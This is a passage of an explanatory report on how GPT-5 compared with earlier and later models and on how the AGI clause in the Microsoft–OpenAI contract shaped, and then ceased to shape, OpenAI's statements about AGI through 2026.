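Epoch AI also found dramatic gains on other benchmarks for both models, but that comparison is weaker because it chose tests that were prominent at the time and that the older model had struggled with, which makes any successor look good. The 25-fold figure is also uncertain. METR's new estimates imply about 60-fold growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though METR did not re-estimate GPT-3, and in March 2026 it corrected a further mistake in its calculations. GPT-5 was a very large step from GPT-4 on either set of estimates.

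### Why did it look so small?

Hardly anyone in August 2025 was comparing GPT-5 with the GPT-4 of March 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 in between, and each had made GPT-5 less surprising. On METR's first estimates, the time horizon doubled 4.7 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5, with 4.1 of those doublings reached by o3. Someone who used o3 every day saw only about the last eighth of that improvement. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* called the model more of an incremental update than a breakthrough, which is fair as a comparison with o3.

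GPT-4 had a weaker predecessor to improve on than GPT-5 did. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes GPT-3.5 as useful as a proof of concept and not for much else. GPT-4 also had little competition. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities for about a year, but that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and a typical leader has lasted about seven weeks. Marcus predicted that GPT-5 wouldn't stay ahead for more than a couple of months, which was reasonable, but would have been reasonable for almost any model of the period, including those that were clear improvements.

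The size of the step also depended on the user. Free users who had known only GPT-4o now had a reasoning model, which is presumably why Wildeford's subtitle calls GPT-5 a giant leap for normal people. But many of them used ChatGPT for conversation, where better reasoning makes little difference. Altman made a similar point that August, telling reporters that the models had "already saturated the chat use case", according to Futurism.

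### Altman and Brockman reply

In an interview that WIRED published in autumn 2025, Altman conceded that "the vibes were kind of bad at launch" but said they were now great. According to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Defends GPT-5*, his main defense was that GPT-5 had begun to help physicists and biologists with important work. Most people don't do that kind of work and wouldn't notice, which may well explain some of the disappointment, but OpenAI gave no specific examples to support the claim.

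Responding to the criticism that making models bigger no longer works, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said GPT-5's improvement came more from better training than from size. OpenAI had relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces those that earn good grades, and on data that the model generates itself. Brockman said that when a model is dumb, developers simply train a bigger version, but a smart model can produce material worth learning from.

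This concedes part of Marcus's argument. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent much of late 2024 on a model called Orion, which it meant to release as GPT-5 but released as GPT-4.5 because the improvement was too small. So by 2025 both OpenAI and Marcus had reasons to doubt that just making models larger was enough. They disagreed about whether language models needed better training or a different design.

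Altman also changed how he described AGI. In January he had written that OpenAI knew how to build it, and in August he had named an ability that GPT-5 lacked. In the WIRED interview he described AGI as a process that gradually transforms the economy, with no fixed endpoint. He also emphasized scientific discovery more than replacing human labor, although OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. If AGI is a process, it makes little sense to ask whether a particular model has reached it, and his August statement that GPT-5 is not AGI loses most of its meaning.

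### Did AI plateau?

Critics who said AI had plateaued were making a forecast as well as judging GPT-5, and the forecast has done badly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, around the time reasoning models were on the rise, so the critics were announcing a plateau during a period of unusually fast progress.

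METR has seen no sign that growth in time horizons is slowing. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, about seven times its first estimate for GPT-5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, the test Rovatsos had cited. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a revised FrontierMath, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), which found that OpenAI had changed several other scores on the launch page but not this one.

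The case for calling GPT-5 a significant step rests on measurements of GPT-5 itself, which put it far ahead of GPT-4 and moderately ahead of o3. Later models' scores don't strengthen that case, because they reflect later training and could have been the same a year later even if GPT-5 had improved less.

Marcus's better objection, made to the New Yorker and reprinted by Futurism, was that he didn't hear many companies calling the 2025 models a lot more useful than the 2024 ones, whatever the benchmarks showed. GPT-5's very low score on the Remote Labor Index supports his view for that summer, though later models have done far better. His complaint that hallucinations persist has stayed valid for longer. Fortune reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on one of OpenAI's own tests, compared with 12.2% for the model before it.

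## What hung on the word AGI in the Microsoft contract, and what has OpenAI said since?

When Altman said that GPT-5 was not AGI, OpenAI was renegotiating a contract with Microsoft in which AGI was a legal term. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, and reaching AGI would have changed those rights. This AGI clause raised the suspicion that Altman had chosen his words with the contract in mind.

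### The clause in August 2025

Neither company had published the contract by then, so most of what outsiders knew about the clause came from journalists' sources. One public hint was in OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the partnership, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI said it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", which implied that it would keep AGI for itself.

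The contract's definition of AGI became public only in May 2026, when the 2019 agreement became an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, reports that the 36-page document uses the Charter definition almost word for word, except that it describes one system instead of several.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. WIRED had reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's board would make the decision and that a declaration would limit Microsoft's access to later technology.

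In December 2024, The Information reported a second test, from a 2023 agreement, that other outlets call "sufficient AGI." In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. OpenAI needed a system that could earn the money, but didn't need to have earned it yet. That seems hard to prove in advance, and WIRED reported that Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had passed. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029.

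The reports disagree on how the two tests fitted together. The Decoder says the profit requirement was added to the definition about valuable work, so a system would have to meet both. WIRED says the tests were separate, and the board could still declare AGI under the Charter definition alone. That would have given OpenAI much more power over Microsoft.

Evidence from the trial suggests where the $100 billion came from. California Insider describes a memo to Microsoft's board from January 2023, which put the company's target return on its $13 billion at $92 billion. The target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Ignoring inflation, it would double in under four years:

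$$92 \times 1.2^{3.8} \approx 184 \text{ billion dollars}$$

If the profit required by the test rose with the maximum return to investors, the test would have become harder for OpenAI to pass every year. It is unclear from the published reports whether the required profit rose this way.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained at the trial why access to the technology mattered so much. GeekWire quotes him as saying that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and outsourcing much of its core development. It couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. Microsoft's revenue from the relationship was still far below the target. Quartz (2026) reports that Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion.

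Microsoft may have had less to lose from an AGI declaration than this suggests. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. That is hard to reconcile with the usual account, in which a declaration cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's later technology. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the full text of the 2023 agreement.

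The clause also restricted Microsoft's own research. OpenAI confirmed this only indirectly, by announcing in October 2025 that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI".

### The unreleased paper

WIRED's June 2025 report was mainly about an unpublished OpenAI paper, *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, which set out a version of the company's five-level scale. Some of WIRED's sources said the paper's specific claims about future abilities could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI, and that the Microsoft partnership was one reason OpenAI held the paper back. OpenAI denied that it had withheld the ideas to protect the partnership and called the levels an early attempt at classification.

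The sources' explanation is plausible, because a board that can declare AGI under a vague definition loses some freedom once the company's researchers publish a detailed scale. But Altman was already discussing the levels publicly in November 2024, so OpenAI was hardly hiding the basic idea. A company can also have ordinary reasons for not publishing a paper that ranks abilities nobody has built yet.

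### Did the contract shape Altman's statement?

OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company and needed Microsoft's consent. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if the conversion didn't happen by the end of 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* reports that the companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September, the month after the GPT-5 briefing. Calling GPT-5 AGI during the companies' negotiations could have caused them to fail.

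Declaring AGI could also have helped OpenAI. If the usual account of the clause is right, a declaration would have let OpenAI keep its later models from Microsoft, and even the threat of one gave it bargaining power. But the threat only helped if Microsoft believed it. With GPT-5, the board would have had to argue that a model whose work experts usually ranked below a professional's could outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If the profit test applied too, the board would also have had to show that GPT-5 could earn about $100 billion. OpenAI would probably have lost that argument, and making it would have put the conversion at risk.

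This counts against the contract explanation, because if GPT-5 was plainly not AGI under the contract's definition, Altman didn't need a hidden reason to say so.

The contract explanation accounts for Altman's tone a little better. "Generally intelligent" and the spokesperson's "meets some early criteria for AGI" both stopped short of declaring AGI but left OpenAI able to do so credibly later. But a company launching a product would be likely to say such things anyway. And if Altman had called GPT-5 AGI, the same theory could have explained that as pressure on Microsoft, so it doesn't predict much.

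Altman's remark almost certainly had no contractual effect. According to WIRED, the decision to declare AGI belonged to the board, and Altman was one director talking to reporters on a video call. The board could still have reached a different conclusion later. But if it had declared GPT-5 to be AGI that autumn, Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted his denial.

There is no known direct evidence of Altman's motive, such as a message or testimony connecting the remark to the negotiations. Another explanation is possible, because people with no stake in OpenAI's side of the contract were backing away from the word at the same time. Goldman's article in Fortune mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted in April 2025 that AGI would arrive within three to five years but by August was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and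 the White House AI adviser David Sacks both called AGI "overhyped".

Altman's later remarks also count against the contract explanation. In December 2025, when declaring AGI could still have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft, he suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that we might already have passed AGI. Windows Central quotes him adding, "we've got it wrong with AGI, we never defined that". OpenAI had defined it twice, in the Charter and in the contract. If he had been choosing his words about AGI for legal reasons, he would probably have been more careful.

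The contract very likely made OpenAI cautious about *formally* declaring AGI. It is much less likely that it changed Altman's answer about GPT-5.

### How the clause ended

The companies announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft supported the conversion and held about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) said it could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the claim. The announcement didn't include the panel's members or the criteria they would use.

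Microsoft's most important rights also stopped depending on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. It could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. However, any models it built with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared had to stay under a limit on computing power, which the companies set well above what the leading models of the time used.

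AGI still mattered for three things:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to selling access to its models through the Azure cloud service, lasted until AGI.

OpenAI therefore had a simpler reason to declare AGI than before, since a successful declaration would end its payments. That makes the panel seem like a real check on OpenAI. Microsoft had given up a veto over the conversion, and in return OpenAI could no longer decide by itself whether it had reached AGI, a decision worth billions of dollars.

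On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same".

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms two months later, in an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. It keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.

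| | August 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board (reported) | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's rights to models | Limited after AGI (reported) | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Terms not published | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap |
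| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Restricted | Allowed | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were capped, and OpenAI became free to sell elsewhere, which ended Microsoft's exclusivity. In return, OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments early by declaring AGI, so Microsoft no longer risked a panel ending them.

The April announcement doesn't contain the word AGI. Willison, a programmer who tracked the clause's wording from 2019 onwards, inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in force, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. Willison also recalls a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and parts ways with them. Under the April terms, OpenAI couldn't do this before 2032, and Microsoft would still be a major shareholder afterwards.

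The inference was slightly incomplete because the announcement did not mention Microsoft's access to research methods, which had also depended on AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, mostly settled the question in September 2026, when he told reporters that the contract no longer had an AGI trigger.

### What OpenAI has said since

Altman soon became more confident about AGI. In July 2026 he said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that it was "very close" and that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's latest model, was near the threshold, according to 龙's article *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

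The following month he told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system that it would call AGI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). This forecast is much narrower than the four-year window he had given Bloomberg in January 2025, but it is easier to fulfill than it sounds because it depends on what OpenAI chooses to call the system. The system also needn't be on sale, so outsiders may have no way of testing it.

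In the same interview, Altman said he expected OpenAI's next model, Astra, to be the first that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". He had used almost the same phrase about GPT-5 a year earlier, but said at the time that the ability it was missing was learning after release. He now emphasized invention, as he had begun to do in his WIRED interview in autumn 2025.

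OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". How much he claimed depends on which of his remarks one reads:

- In Fried (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but says only that "it might be about this model".
- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, relays a firmer version from the Washington Post, in which he leaves readers to decide whether Astra qualifies and adds, "I think we're there."
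- Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from The New Stack in which he calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thinks it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era has begun.

These remarks are compatible if Brockman was giving his own opinion and not OpenAI's official position. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied, according to The New Stack, that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

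That reply is the closest thing to evidence for the contract explanation. When asked about a formal declaration, Brockman brought up the contract himself, and he spoke more freely about AGI than Altman had when the clause was in force. But Astra was a far better model than GPT-5, so OpenAI had better grounds for the claim as well as less to lose by making it. It also had other reasons to want attention. eWeek reports that OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing by 2027 and had fallen behind Anthropic in revenue.

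### Was Astra AGI?

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compares Brockman's claim with the Charter definition. Astra's most striking score for this comparison is 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can handle unfamiliar problems. Franzen cautions that OpenAI ran the test with its own harness, the software that manages a model's work, while other models' scores may come from different setups. In August, the chipmaker NVIDIA had reported 100% on the test's public set of 25 environments and 183 levels with its own system, which shows how much such software can contribute. Solving unfamiliar puzzles also doesn't show that a model outperforms people at most paid work, as the Charter definition requires. Astra fails about four in five projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it doesn't yet seem to meet that definition, even though it does some kinds of work extremely well.

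Siegler, who writes about the technology industry, thinks OpenAI was using AGI as a marketing term and finds this disappointing. He expects nothing to change overnight, and complains that his computer still can't arrange his mother's trip home from the airport. That complaint is partly about products rather than the model's abilities. He also notes that earlier models helped supervise Astra's training, and argues that if that work accelerates, it will matter far more than anyone's declaration of AGI.

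Researchers disagreed about Astra partly because they expected different things of an AGI. Ben Goertzel, one of the people who championed the idea of AGI before companies adopted it, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Astra only did faster what he could do himself. This is an odd objection, since a machine that could do everything a good researcher does would be AGI by most definitions. His other objection, that the model lacks a creative spark, is more relevant. OpenAI could respond by citing Astra's contribution to an improved result on gaps between prime numbers, though one such result doesn't show how inventive the model is in general.

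Joscha Bach, another early advocate, objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power. People do learn from far less, but his standard would rule out any current language model, however well it worked, and neither the Charter nor the contract mentions efficiency.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks OpenAI is late to recognize AGI. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On this view, GPT-5 was also AGI, and Altman was wrong to deny it in August 2025. But Altman did call the model generally intelligent, so the two men disagree more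 about how much ability the term "AGI" should require than about GPT-5 itself.

In late October 2026, Altman appeared on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) summarizes the conversation as covering flaws that models had found in the programming language PHP, the unsolved problem of confining superhuman models during tests, and OpenAI's experiments with proofs for hard mathematical problems such as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. These are closer to the inventions he had told TIME to expect than anything he could cite for GPT-5. The summary mentions superhuman models but not AGI.
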